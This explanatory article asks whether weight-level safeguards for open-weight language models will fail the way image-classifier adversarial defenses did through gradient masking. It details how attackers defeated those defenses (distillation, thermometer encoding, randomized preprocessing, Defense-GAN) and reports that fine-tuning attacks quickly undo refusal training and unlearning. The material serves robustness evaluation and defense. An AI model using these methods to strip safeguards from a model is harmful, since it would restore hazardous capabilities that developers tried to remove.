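# Will weight-level safeguards for open-weight language models repeat the failures of image-classifier defenses?

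## Open weights, white-box attacks and what a gradient can hide

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and change. A company that serves a model from its own computers can filter what goes in and out, watch for abuse, close accounts and withdraw a dangerous version. It can do none of this for a copy on somebody else's machine. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who holds the weights can easily switch off a filter that came with them, and that nothing reliably stops people from using and sharing the copies they already have. The paper contrasts two OpenAI releases. When outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update of the hosted model GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version.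 It cannot do this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download over three million times a month.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organization Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, treats safety training as the only mitigation that still applies after a model's weights are released. On this view, the remaining risk depends largely on whether the safety training survives further training by other people. This matters more as open models improve. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), advanced open-weight models tend to trail the proprietary frontier by only several months.

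Researchers have therefore proposed a range of weight-level defenses, meaning safeguards stored in the model's parameters with no outside filter or monitor. It is hard to tell how good they are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the reliable evaluation of such safeguards as still challenging, and their effectiveness against real attacks as uncertain. Casper and colleagues observe that the inventors of these defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, whereas the best result that outside testers have confirmed is around several hundred training steps. (One step usually processes several examples, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the contrast is clearly intended.)

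Image-classifier defenses are a precedent for defenses that look much stronger in their inventors' tests than in anyone else's. Between 2016 and 2020, researchers published dozens of defenses for these classifiers, which assign a label such as "cat" or "stop sign" to a picture, and other researchers quickly broke most of them. Many of the broken defenses made the attacker's main tool, the gradient, useless without making the classifier any harder to fool. The question is whether weight-level defenses for language models have the same fault. Answering it requires knowing what a gradient is, how an attacker uses it, and how it can fail.

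### Loss, gradients and adversarial examples

A neural network computes an output from an input and its weights. To train it, a developer chooses a loss, a number that is large when the output is bad and small when it is good. For a classifier, the usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The loss is 0 when p is 1, about 0.7 when p is 0.5, and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each quantity the developer could change, each giving how fast the loss rises as that quantity increases. Gradient descent moves every weight slightly against its slope, computes the slopes again, and repeats this many thousands of times.

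An attacker can run the same computation but hold the weights fixed and change the pixels of a picture to increase the loss. A few such steps often make an undefended classifier mislabel a picture that looks unchanged to a person. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines it as a picture x′ that is a small distance D(x, x′) from the original picture x and that the classifier gives a label different from the true label of x. The perturbation budget, written ε, sets the limit on that distance. In much of the image literature, ε is the largest permitted change to any one pixel, commonly 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 8 brightness levels out of 256.

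With a budget in hand one can say exactly what robustness means. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give as one common definition the worst-case loss within the budget:

average over pictures x with true label y of [ max L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with D(x, x′) < ε ]

Here f is the classifier and L is the loss. The outer average is easy to estimate from a few hundred pictures. The inner maximum is usually intractable because nobody can try every x′ within the budget, so evaluators use the worst x′ their attack found instead. Most of the problems described below come from this substitution.

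The attack also assumes white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients. Image researchers made this assumption out of caution. Carlini and colleagues justify it by Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Anyone attacking an open-weight model actually has this access, because the developer has released the weights to everyone.

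### Refusals, jailbreaks and fine-tuning

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it is trained with a loss on its prediction of the next token. Developers usually follow this with refusal training, which trains the model further on examples of declining harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets such a model to comply anyway. It is the closest counterpart to an adversarial example, but the two differ in important ways. Tokens are discrete, so an attacker cannot follow a gradient to change one slightly. Attackers can also write whatever they like, so there is no natural limit on how much they may change the input. Finally, deciding whether an answer is harmful is less clear-cut than checking whether a label is wrong. *Position* (2025), a paper on adversarial machine learning for language models, argues from difficulties like these that the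 field now studies problems that are less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate than the old ones.

Someone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means continuing the training of the finished model on new data, as well as prompt it. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. It stores the correction for each large table of weights as the product of two thin tables. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights has about 16.8 million entries, while the two thin tables for a rank-16 correction have about 131,000 in total, less than 1% as many. This makes fine-tuning possible on modest hardware. Harmful fine-tuning is further training of a released model to make it comply with harmful requests.

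Refusal training changes only whether a model uses its knowledge, and leaves that knowledge in place. Unlearning is training meant to remove a body of knowledge altogether. Researchers often check it with WMDP-Bio, a four-option multiple-choice test used as a proxy for hazardous biology knowledge, on which guessing scores 25%. Regaining the knowledge through further training is called relearning.

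### Two spaces to search

An attacker with a downloaded model can thus search in two spaces. In input space, the weights stay fixed, and the attacker looks for a prompt, or a change to the model's internal activations (the intermediate numbers it computes between input and output), that produces the forbidden behavior. In weight space, the attacker changes the weights, most often by fine-tuning and sometimes by deleting or editing them directly. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper et al., 2025) instead groups activations with weights, because an attacker needs access to the model itself to alter either. For questions about gradients, whether the weights change matters more. In input space, the attacker follows the gradient of an attack loss, a score for how close the model is to misbehaving. In weight space, the attacker follows the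 gradient of an ordinary training loss, and each step alters the model, including whatever part of it contains the defense. A defense that leaves no useful gradient at the released weights may therefore stop working a few steps away from them.

Refusal training, including stronger variants that train on jailbreaks, is meant to defend against malicious prompts. Other defenses address changes to the weights and aim to make harmful fine-tuning slow or ineffective. Unlearning would defend against both if it worked as intended, because no prompt could draw out knowledge the model no longer had, and an attacker would have to find the material and teach it to the model again.

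Che and colleagues tested this on a version of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, which scored 70% on WMDP-Bio before any unlearning. Eight unlearning methods lowered the score to between 24% and 32%, or about chance. The best of five input-space attacks then raised it only to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method. The best of six attacks on activations or weights raised it to between 57% and 71% for seven of the eight methods, and fine-tuning was especially effective. The eighth method reached only 36%, but the model it produced often had trouble writing fluent text. Most of the knowledge was still there, but an evaluator who had run only the input-space attacks would have concluded that it was gone. Che and colleagues report that 16 steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo state-of-the-art unlearning.

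Resistance to input-space attacks is thus poor evidence of resistance to weight-space attacks. The reverse inference looks somewhat better. In the same experiments, the success of fine-tuning attacks correlated with that of input-space attacks and generally exceeded it, so Che and colleagues propose fine-tuning as a conservative test even for threats that come through the prompt.

### A zero gradient next to a boundary

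The testers recovered the knowledge in these models when they tried another class of attack. A defense can also stop an attack of the right class because of an incidental property of the gradient, as a classifier with a single input can illustrate.

Let the input x be a number between 0 and 1, and let the classifier assign class A the probability p = sigmoid(s(x − 0.5)), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and the constant s sets how steep the curve is. The classifier outputs A whenever p is above 0.5, which happens whenever x is above 0.5, regardless of s. Suppose x = 0.9 and the correct class is A. The loss is −log p, and its slope with respect to x is −s(1 − p).

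With s = 1, p is sigmoid(0.4), or about 0.60, and the slope is about −0.40. Because the slope is negative, the loss rises as x falls. An attacker who follows the slope lowers x and crosses the boundary after a change of 0.4.

With s = 100, p is sigmoid(40), which is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ less than 1. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about sixteen significant digits, so the computer rounds p to exactly 1. Then 1 − p is 0, and so is the slope. An attack that moves x in proportion to the slope therefore leaves x unchanged and fails at every budget.

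| At x = 0.9 | s = 1 | s = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class | 0.60 | 1 (after rounding) |
| Loss | 0.51 | 0 |
| Computed gradient | −0.40 | 0 |
| Distance to the boundary | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The second classifier is no safer than the first, because its boundary is in the same place. An attacker can still evade it by simply trying x = 0.45, or by computing the slope with s = 1 and using the resulting x against the classifier with s = 100.

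Brendel and Bethge (2017) documented a case of this in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, which examined a proposal to protect networks by pushing their units to the flat ends of activation functions such as the sigmoid. They trained a small image classifier this way and attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, which moves each pixel up or down by a fixed amount according to the sign of its gradient. The attack cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 98% to 2.5%, but the saturated network's only from 97.2% to 96.6%, because over 98% of the computed gradient values were exactly zero. For 97.9% of the pictures all of them were zero, so the attack returned those pictures unchanged. Brendel and Bethge then computed the gradient on a copy of the network with less steep sigmoids, and the resulting pictures cut the original saturated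 network's accuracy to 1.7%. They did not have the code behind the original proposal, so they claimed only that its reported robustness might well have the same cause.

In gradient masking, a defense leaves attackers without useful gradients but does not remove the weakness. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, includes gradients that are too small, are too noisy or point in the wrong direction, whether or not the defender intended the effect. His example is a staircase function that rounds each input to one of 255 levels. It barely changes the model's behavior, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so CLEVER, a score meant to estimate robustness without running an attack, rates a fragile model as highly robust. A spiky loss surface can also mask gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere"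 Defense* (2024) describes an image defense whose surface is so spiky that plain gradient descent gets caught in one local dip after another. Much of the spikiness went away when the evaluators switched off the model's random preprocessing. Athalye and colleagues use the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for masking caused by a defense's design, and they divide it into three types.

The arithmetic above also works if x is a weight instead of a pixel. A safeguard might leave the loss on harmful training data flat or jagged around the released weights, so that a first attempt at fine-tuning fails even though weights that produce the harmful behavior are close by.

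### The value of a failed attack

A successful attack shows that a defense is broken, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that it works. As Athalye and colleagues note, an attacker needs to find only one way through, while a defender has to show that there is none. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" for this reason, and they show how little ordinary testing achieves. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching even one failure, but an adversary can search for failures instead of choosing inputs at random.

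Goodfellow points out that a successful attack proves only that the smallest successful perturbation is no larger than the one it used. Security requires a guarantee that no smaller perturbation works, and running attacks cannot provide one. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) similarly notes that when an attack finds nothing within the perturbation budget ε, a stronger attack still might. Language models have an even larger space of possible inputs. Che and colleagues note that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe, and that the worst behavior an evaluation finds is only a lower bound on the worst the model can produce.

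A mathematical proof would remove the difficulty, and a few image defenses come with provable claims. But NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reports that no information-theoretic security proofs exist for the widely used machine learning algorithms, and that developers adopt many protections because they appear to work in practice. The evidence for a defense is therefore mostly a record of failed attacks, and its strength depends on the quality of those attacks. Carlini and colleagues give little credit to standard attacks run with default settings, because these were tuned against earlier defenses and may fail on a new one for reasons unrelated to robustness. They ask instead for adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs with knowledge of the particular defense.

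Defenders are also at a disadvantage because attackers can wait. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) analyzes tools that subtly alter photographs before people post them, to spoil the training of face recognition systems. The alterations have to work against every later system too, because a company can keep the photographs it has collected and wait for a better model. Developers who publish weights face a similar problem. Attackers can study the safeguard indefinitely, with methods that did not exist when the developer tested it, and Tse and colleagues note that a fix reaches only the downstream users who choose to install it. They add that a skilled team can strip a model's safeguards once and publish the result for people with no skill to download.

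Weight-level safeguards probably can't offer an absolute guarantee. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, and that a practical defense can only hope to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous. This is a weaker claim than that no attack works, but it still covers every attack, since it means that none succeeds with less than a certain amount of effort. Gradient masking can make that amount look larger than it is. When an evaluator reports that a safeguard withstood a thousand steps of fine-tuning, the result applies only to the fine-tuning that the evaluator ran. If the safeguard held only because that fine-tuning followed a poor gradient, a better-chosen attack may need only a small fraction of the effort.

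## The image defenses of 2018 and how they were broken

Defensive distillation did to real image classifiers much what s = 100 did to the one-input classifier above. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, proposed it as a way to harden any classifier by retraining it. A classifier first computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. A function called softmax then turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

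pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / [exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + …]

The constant T, called the temperature, is normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains a network at a high temperature, relabels the training pictures with that network's probabilities, and trains a second network with the same architecture on the new labels at the same temperature. In use, the second network runs at T = 1. The inventors hoped these labels would keep the network from fitting its training pictures too tightly, making it less sensitive to small changes in a picture.

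With T = 100, the defense cut the success rate of an attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. Accuracy on unaltered pictures barely changed. The gradients shrank by factors of up to 10³⁰, and Papernot and colleagues attributed the robustness to this, reasoning that an attacker needs large changes if the output barely responds to small ones. They showed mathematically that a higher T shrinks the gradients as long as the logits stay the same, but conceded that the return to T = 1 after training needed further analysis.

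Defensive distillation divides the logits by T during training, so the network learns to make them about T times larger to compensate. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, measured the summed absolute size of the logits and found an average of 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100. If there are two classes and their logits differ by 4, the less likely class has a probability of about 0.018. If the logits differ by 400, that probability is about 10⁻¹⁷⁴. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero, and the gradient is zero as well.

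The fix was to divide the logits by T again before computing the gradient. With this and two other small changes, the old attack got the distilled network to give a chosen wrong label to 96.4% of pictures, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. Against an undistilled network, the same modified attack succeeded on only 86% of pictures. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, followed with three stronger attacks that succeeded every time on distilled networks. They also repeated the inventors' experiment with different temperatures, and the old attack again failed more often as T rose. But under one of the new attacks, the average change needed to fool the network had almost no relation to T (a correlation of −0.05), so raising the temperature had weakened the old attack without moving the decision boundary much.

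Dividing the logits by T did not make the fast gradient sign method work against distilled models, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) had reported that distillation stops this method too. But an earlier paper by Papernot, McDaniel and others, *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), had already shown a way around the defense. The attackers trained a substitute model to imitate the distilled one, using only the labels it returned, and computed adversarial examples on the substitute. These examples fooled the distilled model at every temperature tested, although the same method failed when applied to that model directly. The paper introduced the term "gradient masking" for defenses with this weakness. In *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), the inventors of defensive distillation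 accepted that attackers could evade the original method, and they proposed a variant.

### Ten detectors

Because adversarial examples had proved so hard to classify correctly, other researchers tried to detect and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. Six were much less effective than their inventors believed, even when the attacker did not know a detector was there. Against an attacker with full knowledge, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data.

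Weak test attacks explain part of this. One detector, which uses the classifier's internal activations, caught 99% of adversarial examples from simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81%, and it also rejected 28% of ordinary images. Another detector worked on MNIST because the border pixels of the digit images are almost always exactly zero, while adversarial examples usually have slightly positive values there. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, which has no such border.

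The detector that held up best used dropout, which switches off random parts of a network. It ran each picture through 30 random versions of the classifier and rejected the picture if the answers varied too much. The first attempt to break it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. The attack worked by minimizing

(distance from the original picture)² + c × ℓ(x′)

where ℓ is a loss that falls as x′ comes closer to fooling both classifier and detector, and c sets the balance between the two terms. The measure of disagreement among the 30 answers varied over such a wide range that no value of c worked. Carlini and Wagner then dropped this measure. They sampled several fixed versions of the network and looked for one picture that fooled all of them, and 98% of these pictures evaded the detector. The attack did have to change the CIFAR-10 pictures about five times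 as much as it would without a detector, though people still could not see the change. Most of the ten detectors failed because nobody had designed an attack against them, which has little to do with gradients. The dropout detector is closer to gradient masking, because a poorly scaled loss had defeated even an attack designed for it.

### Nine defenses at one conference

By 2018, researchers were routinely testing their defenses with strong iterative attacks. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, accepted 13 papers on defenses that year. Nine of them claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Athalye and colleagues examined these nine defenses and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly, under the threat models that the defenses' designers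 had chosen.

The table shows the share of pictures each defended model still labeled correctly under their attacks. A "per pixel" budget is the usual ε, and an "on average" budget limits the root-mean-square change over the whole picture. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Defense | Gradient problem | Data | Budget | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel | 0% |
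| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel | 5% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet | 0.005 on average | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0.031 per pixel | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 0.005 on average | 55% |
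| Adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 per pixel | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 per pixel | 15% |

Random guessing scores 10% on CIFAR-10, so all four broken defenses tested on it did worse than chance. Athalye and colleagues did not break the last two defenses in the table, adversarial training and its cascade version. Adversarial training trains the classifier on adversarial examples, and the cascade version takes some of those examples from a model trained earlier. Several inventors had also combined their method with adversarial training, but the table shows each of those methods alone.

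The inventors had tried hard to evaluate their defenses, and most of their papers spent about half their length on it. In at least three cases they ran into the gradient problem and counted it as a strength, or as a reason not to worry about stronger attacks. Athalye and colleagues checked their work by first reproducing the original results with the same, weaker attacks. They also showed their findings to the inventors and published their code.

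### Shattered gradients and a stand-in slope

Athalye and colleagues call a gradient shattered when it is nonexistent or incorrect, either because a step of the defense has no usable slope or because the arithmetic is unstable. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of l ones and zeros, where l is the number of levels. Entry k is 1 if the value exceeds k/l. With ten levels, 0.47 and 0.49 both become four ones followed by six zeros. A small change to the pixel usually changes nothing in the row, so the slope is zero almost everywhere.

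The remedy, called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, is simplest for a defense that cleans up a picture with a preprocessor g before passing it to an ordinary classifier f. The defended model computes f(g(x)). For a single input, the chain rule of calculus gives its slope as

slope of f(g(x)) at x = f′(g(x)) × g′(x)

If g is a staircase, g′(x) is zero almost everywhere, and so is the product f′(g(x))g′(x). But a preprocessor has to leave the picture recognizable, so g(x) must stay close to x, which means the average slope of g over many stairs is about 1. The attacker therefore replaces g′(x) with 1 and uses f′(g(x)) as the slope of f(g(x)).

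The one-input classifier with s = 1 illustrates this. Let g round x to the nearest tenth, and start at x = 0.93, where class A is correct. The model receives 0.9. The true slope of the loss is zero, because x still rounds to 0.9 after a slight change. The stand-in slope is the slope of the undefended loss at 0.9, which is −0.40. Each step moves x by a quarter of the stand-in slope, so the first step lowers x to 0.83. The model now receives 0.8, where the slope is −0.43, and x falls to 0.72. The stand-in slopes are all incorrect, but they move x in the right direction, and after five steps x is 0.37, the model receives 0.4, and the label is wrong.

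The attacker replaces g only on the backward pass, which computes the gradient. The forward pass, which computes the output, still uses the real g, because otherwise the attacker would be searching for pictures that fool a different model. When Athalye and colleagues replaced g on both passes, the attack failed completely on PixelDefend and was many times less effective on thermometer encoding. Even when g is replaced only on the backward pass, the gradient is approximate, so the attack often needs more steps.

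The same method works for any layer without a useful slope, as long as the attacker can find a smooth function that roughly matches it. For thermometer encoding, the attacker replaces each jump from 0 to 1 with a gradual ramp. Buckman et al. (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, had reported that combining the encoding with adversarial training raised the best CIFAR-10 accuracy under the strongest known white-box attack from 50.00% to 79.16%. The new attack cut the combined model's accuracy to 30%, well below that of adversarial training alone, probably because the combined model had trained only on adversarial examples from a weak attack.

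The input transformations in the table include reducing the number of brightness levels, JPEG compression, and rebuilding a picture from patches of clean ones. Their inventors had reported over 60% accuracy on ImageNet with the strongest of them. An attack reduced this to zero by treating each transformation as if it left the picture unchanged on the backward pass, and by averaging over the randomness in some of them. Breaking local intrinsic dimensionality, a measure of how a picture's neighbors are spaced, required no new gradient. Its inventors had proposed it as a way to study adversarial examples and told Athalye and colleagues that they did not intend it as a defense. When used as a detector, it missed 97% of the adversarial examples that an attacker had made without knowing about it and that the classifier got wrong with very high confidence.

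### Averaging over the randomness

Some defenses make random choices each time they classify a picture. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) proposed resizing each 299-pixel-wide picture to a random width between 299 and 330 pixels and placing it at random inside a 331-pixel frame. A picture of width r fits in (332 − r)² positions, which gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. In one experiment that allowed only four positions, adversarial examples from iterative attacks still transferred poorly from one position to another, and the researchers concluded that the randomness worked. Combined with an adversarially trained model, the defense took second place in the contest described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018).

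An attacker who computes the gradient for one random choice gets a picture that fools the model for that choice. But the attacker actually wants a picture that fools the model on average over the random transformations t, and the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

gradient of E[f(t(x))] = E[gradient of f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) × (sum of the gradients for k random choices of t)

E stands for the average over t. A modest k is often enough. Suppose the average slope for some pixel is 1 and the random choice adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 5. A single sample then has the correct sign only 58% of the time. Averaging 100 samples reduces the standard deviation to 0.5, and the sign is correct about 98% of the time.

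The inventors' strongest attack used a small fixed set of resizing patterns and reduced the model's accuracy to 32.8%. They dismissed attacking over many more patterns as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues sampled fresh patterns at each step and reduced accuracy to zero, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the picture ten times out of ten. The same method, averaging over 10 random samples at each step, also broke stochastic activation pruning, which randomly switches off units inside the network. Its inventors had tested it only against a single-step attack.

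### Long computations and a change of variables

The chain rule multiplies one slope for every step of a computation, so having many steps can make the gradient vanish or explode. Over 200 steps, a factor of 0.9 per step gives a product of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, and a factor of 1.1 gives about 2 × 10⁸. A gradient that small or that large is little use to an attacker.

Defense-GAN uses a generator G, a network trained to turn a list of random numbers z into a realistic picture. To classify a picture x, the defense uses many steps of gradient descent to search for the z whose picture G(z) is closest to x, then classifies G(z) instead of x. G is meant to produce only natural-looking pictures, so the search should remove the attacker's changes. *Defense-GAN* (2018) reports that the method was effective against most commonly considered attacks. A white-box attacker who follows the gradient back through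 the whole search makes almost no progress.

The third remedy is to avoid differentiating through the search. The attacker finds a smooth function h whose outputs pass through the whole cleaning procedure g unchanged, so that g(h(z)) = h(z) for every z. The attacker then writes the picture as x = h(z) and adjusts z instead of the pixels. The defended model computes f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z)), so the attacker no longer needs to differentiate through g. For Defense-GAN, h is the generator G, because the closest picture to G(z) that G can produce should be G(z) itself. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's pictures every time, with changes less than one and a half times as large as an undefended classifier requires.

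These examples would defeat a perfect version of Defense-GAN, but they failed against the real one because its imperfect search often ends at a slightly different picture, which the classifier labels correctly. A second attack, with a stand-in slope for the search, succeeded 45% of the time, so the table shows 55% accuracy and the break counts as partial. The defense's remaining strength thus came from the flaw in its search, and the principle behind it had failed. A stand-in slope also broke PixelDefend, which cleans pictures with a different kind of generative model. Its inventors had reported 46% accuracy and ruled out an attack on the full system because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required.

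Athalye and colleagues do not consider a model more robust just because attacking it takes more effort, such as ten seconds instead of one to find an adversarial example. Weight-level defenses can't easily meet this standard, since they are designed to increase the effort that harmful fine-tuning takes.

### The warning signs

An evaluator can often notice masking before anyone finds an attack that gets around it. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking that would be impossible, or very unlikely, if the gradient-based attack were working properly.

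An iterative attack should do at least as well as a one-step attack, because it can take the same first step and then improve on it. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck. A white-box attack should also do at least as well as a black-box attack, which uses only the model's answers, because a white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can. Yet black-box attacks had beaten white-box ones against distillation, and against thermometer encoding in its inventors' own results. With adversarial training added, the encoded model kept 80% accuracy under their white-box attack but only 67% on adversarial examples made for another model.

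*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) found the same sign in models not designed to mask their gradients. A classifier trained on adversarial examples from a one-step attack learned to distort its own gradient close to each picture. It resisted direct one-step attacks but made more errors on examples transferred from other models. Taking a small random step before computing the gradient made the direct attack stronger. This case is relevant to language models because developers also train some weight-level defenses against a simulated attacker.

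With no limit on the perturbation, an attack should always succeed, because the attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else. Yet the Defense-GAN paper reported white-box tests in which an unlimited attack fooled the most vulnerable model only 30% of the time and the strongest less than 5%. These results show that the attack was faulty and are little evidence about the defense. Raising the limit should also never lower the success rate, since every picture allowed under the smaller limit is allowed under the larger one, and raising it greatly should increase the rate substantially. Finally, if trying 100,000 random points within the limit turns up an adversarial example where the gradient-based attack found none, the gradient is leading the attack away from examples that are easy to find.

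Athalye and colleagues warn that these signs may not catch every case of masking, but later researchers have sometimes treated the list as a test that a defense can pass. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) checks a new defense for all five signs. A 40-step attack cut accuracy to 44.83%, compared with 76.81% for a single-step attack and 70.13% for examples transferred from another model. Accuracy fell steadily as the perturbation limit grew and reached zero when there was effectively no limit. Random search found no adversarial examples that the gradient attack had missed. The paper concludes, plausibly, that the defense does not use gradient masking, but the results only rule out masking severe enough to produce one of the signs. The paper also reports a stronger white-box attack that cut accuracy to 39.43%, so the 40-step attack had missed some adversarial examples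 even though the defense showed none of the five signs.

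## The thirteen defenses of 2020 and what survived

After the 2018 study, researchers attacked their own defenses much harder. Almost no defense papers used an adaptive attack in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. To find out whether the newer defenses were stronger, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, chose thirteen from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences. Twelve protect image classifiers and one protects speech recognition. The researchers broke all thirteen, and twelve of the thirteen teams that developed the defenses confirmed the results.

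"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" chose its thirteen defenses for variety, with one example of each idea, so its result does not give a failure rate for defenses in general. But it reported every defense it had selected, and its attacks needed no new techniques. The defenses' inventors already had the tools for a proper evaluation and had used them badly.

### Masking on purpose

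One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, masks gradients deliberately. In each layer, it keeps the k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero. Suppose a layer has three units with outputs 0.50, 0.49 and 0.10, and k is 1. The next layer receives (0.50, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the picture makes the first two outputs 0.49 and 0.50, the next layer receives (0, 0.50, 0) instead. The loss therefore consists of many small plateaus at different heights. The gradient gives the slope of the plateau that the picture is on and doesn't reflect the jump at its edge.

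The inventors reported that the defense had 50.0% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 when combined with adversarial training, and 13.1% without it. They also tested it against adversarial examples made on an independently trained copy, which they considered the strongest black-box attack. Tramèr and colleagues point out that such examples usually succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50% accuracy or less.

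They began with projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard iterative attack, which moves the picture back inside the perturbation budget whenever a step takes it outside. With 400 steps it found adversarial examples only by chance, it seemed. They then replaced the gradient at the picture with an average over its neighborhood:

g(x) ≈ average of [gradient of L(f(x + δ), y)] over 20,000 random shifts δ

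Each shift is normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 8/255, equal to the attack's perturbation budget. After 100 steps with this averaged slope, accuracy was 0% for the plain version and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training alone gives the same architecture over 40%, so adding the defense removed almost all of that robustness.

### A detector with nothing wrong with its gradients

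*The Odds are Odd*, another of the thirteen, detects adversarial examples by adding noise to a picture. It relies on the idea that noise disturbs adversarial examples more than ordinary pictures. Let y be the class the model predicts and i any other class. The detector computes how much the lead of y over i shrinks when it adds noise δ:

drop = [z_y(x) − z_i(x)] − average of [z_y(x + δ) − z_i(x + δ)]

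Here z stands for the logits. The detector rejects the picture if the drop is above a threshold for any i.

Suppose noise reduces an ordinary picture's lead from 10 to 9, a drop of 1. PGD maximizes the model's confidence in the wrong class, so it might produce a lead of 30 that noise reduces to 12, a drop of 18. An attack that looks for the smallest perturbation stops just past the decision boundary, where noise might reduce a lead of 0.5 to −6, a drop of 6.5. Flagging any drop above 3 catches both attacks. The inventors also tried averaging PGD over the noise, but this version still maximized confidence and was easy to detect.

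A successful adversarial example has to have an ordinary lead and an ordinary resistance to noise. Tramèr and colleagues therefore picked an ordinary picture x_t from another class and searched for the x′ within the budget that minimized

(z(x′) − z(x_t))², summed over all classes

This attack fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught only 17% of the examples when it used one source of noise. Averaging the new objective over the noise reduced that to 0%, while the inventors had reported 71.4%. The gradients had always been usable, but earlier attacks followed the gradient of the wrong quantity.

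### Too few steps, poor losses and wrong targets

The table shows seven of the defenses on CIFAR-10. The budget is about 0.031 per pixel, except for ensemble diversity, where it is 0.01.

| Defense | Main fault in the earlier attack | Accuracy under earlier attack | Accuracy under new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All, adversarially trained | Masked gradient | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Masked gradient | 57% | under 5% |
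| Max-Mahalanobis loss | Loss unsuited to extreme logits | 24% | under 0.5% |
| ME-Net | Randomness not averaged out | 35% | 15% |
| Mixup inference | Randomness averaged too late | 57% | 44% |
| Ensemble diversity | Too few steps | 48% | 0% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Poor loss | 55% | 37% |

Masking clearly explains the first two results and, on a broad definition, the next three. The error-correcting defense applied an exponential and a logarithm that cancel mathematically but make the computed gradient unstable. Its inventors checked for masking but took the fall in accuracy as the perturbation budget grew as a sign of real robustness, even though the model still had nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5. An attacker with that budget can turn every image into the same gray square, which reduces a ten-class model's accuracy to about 10%.

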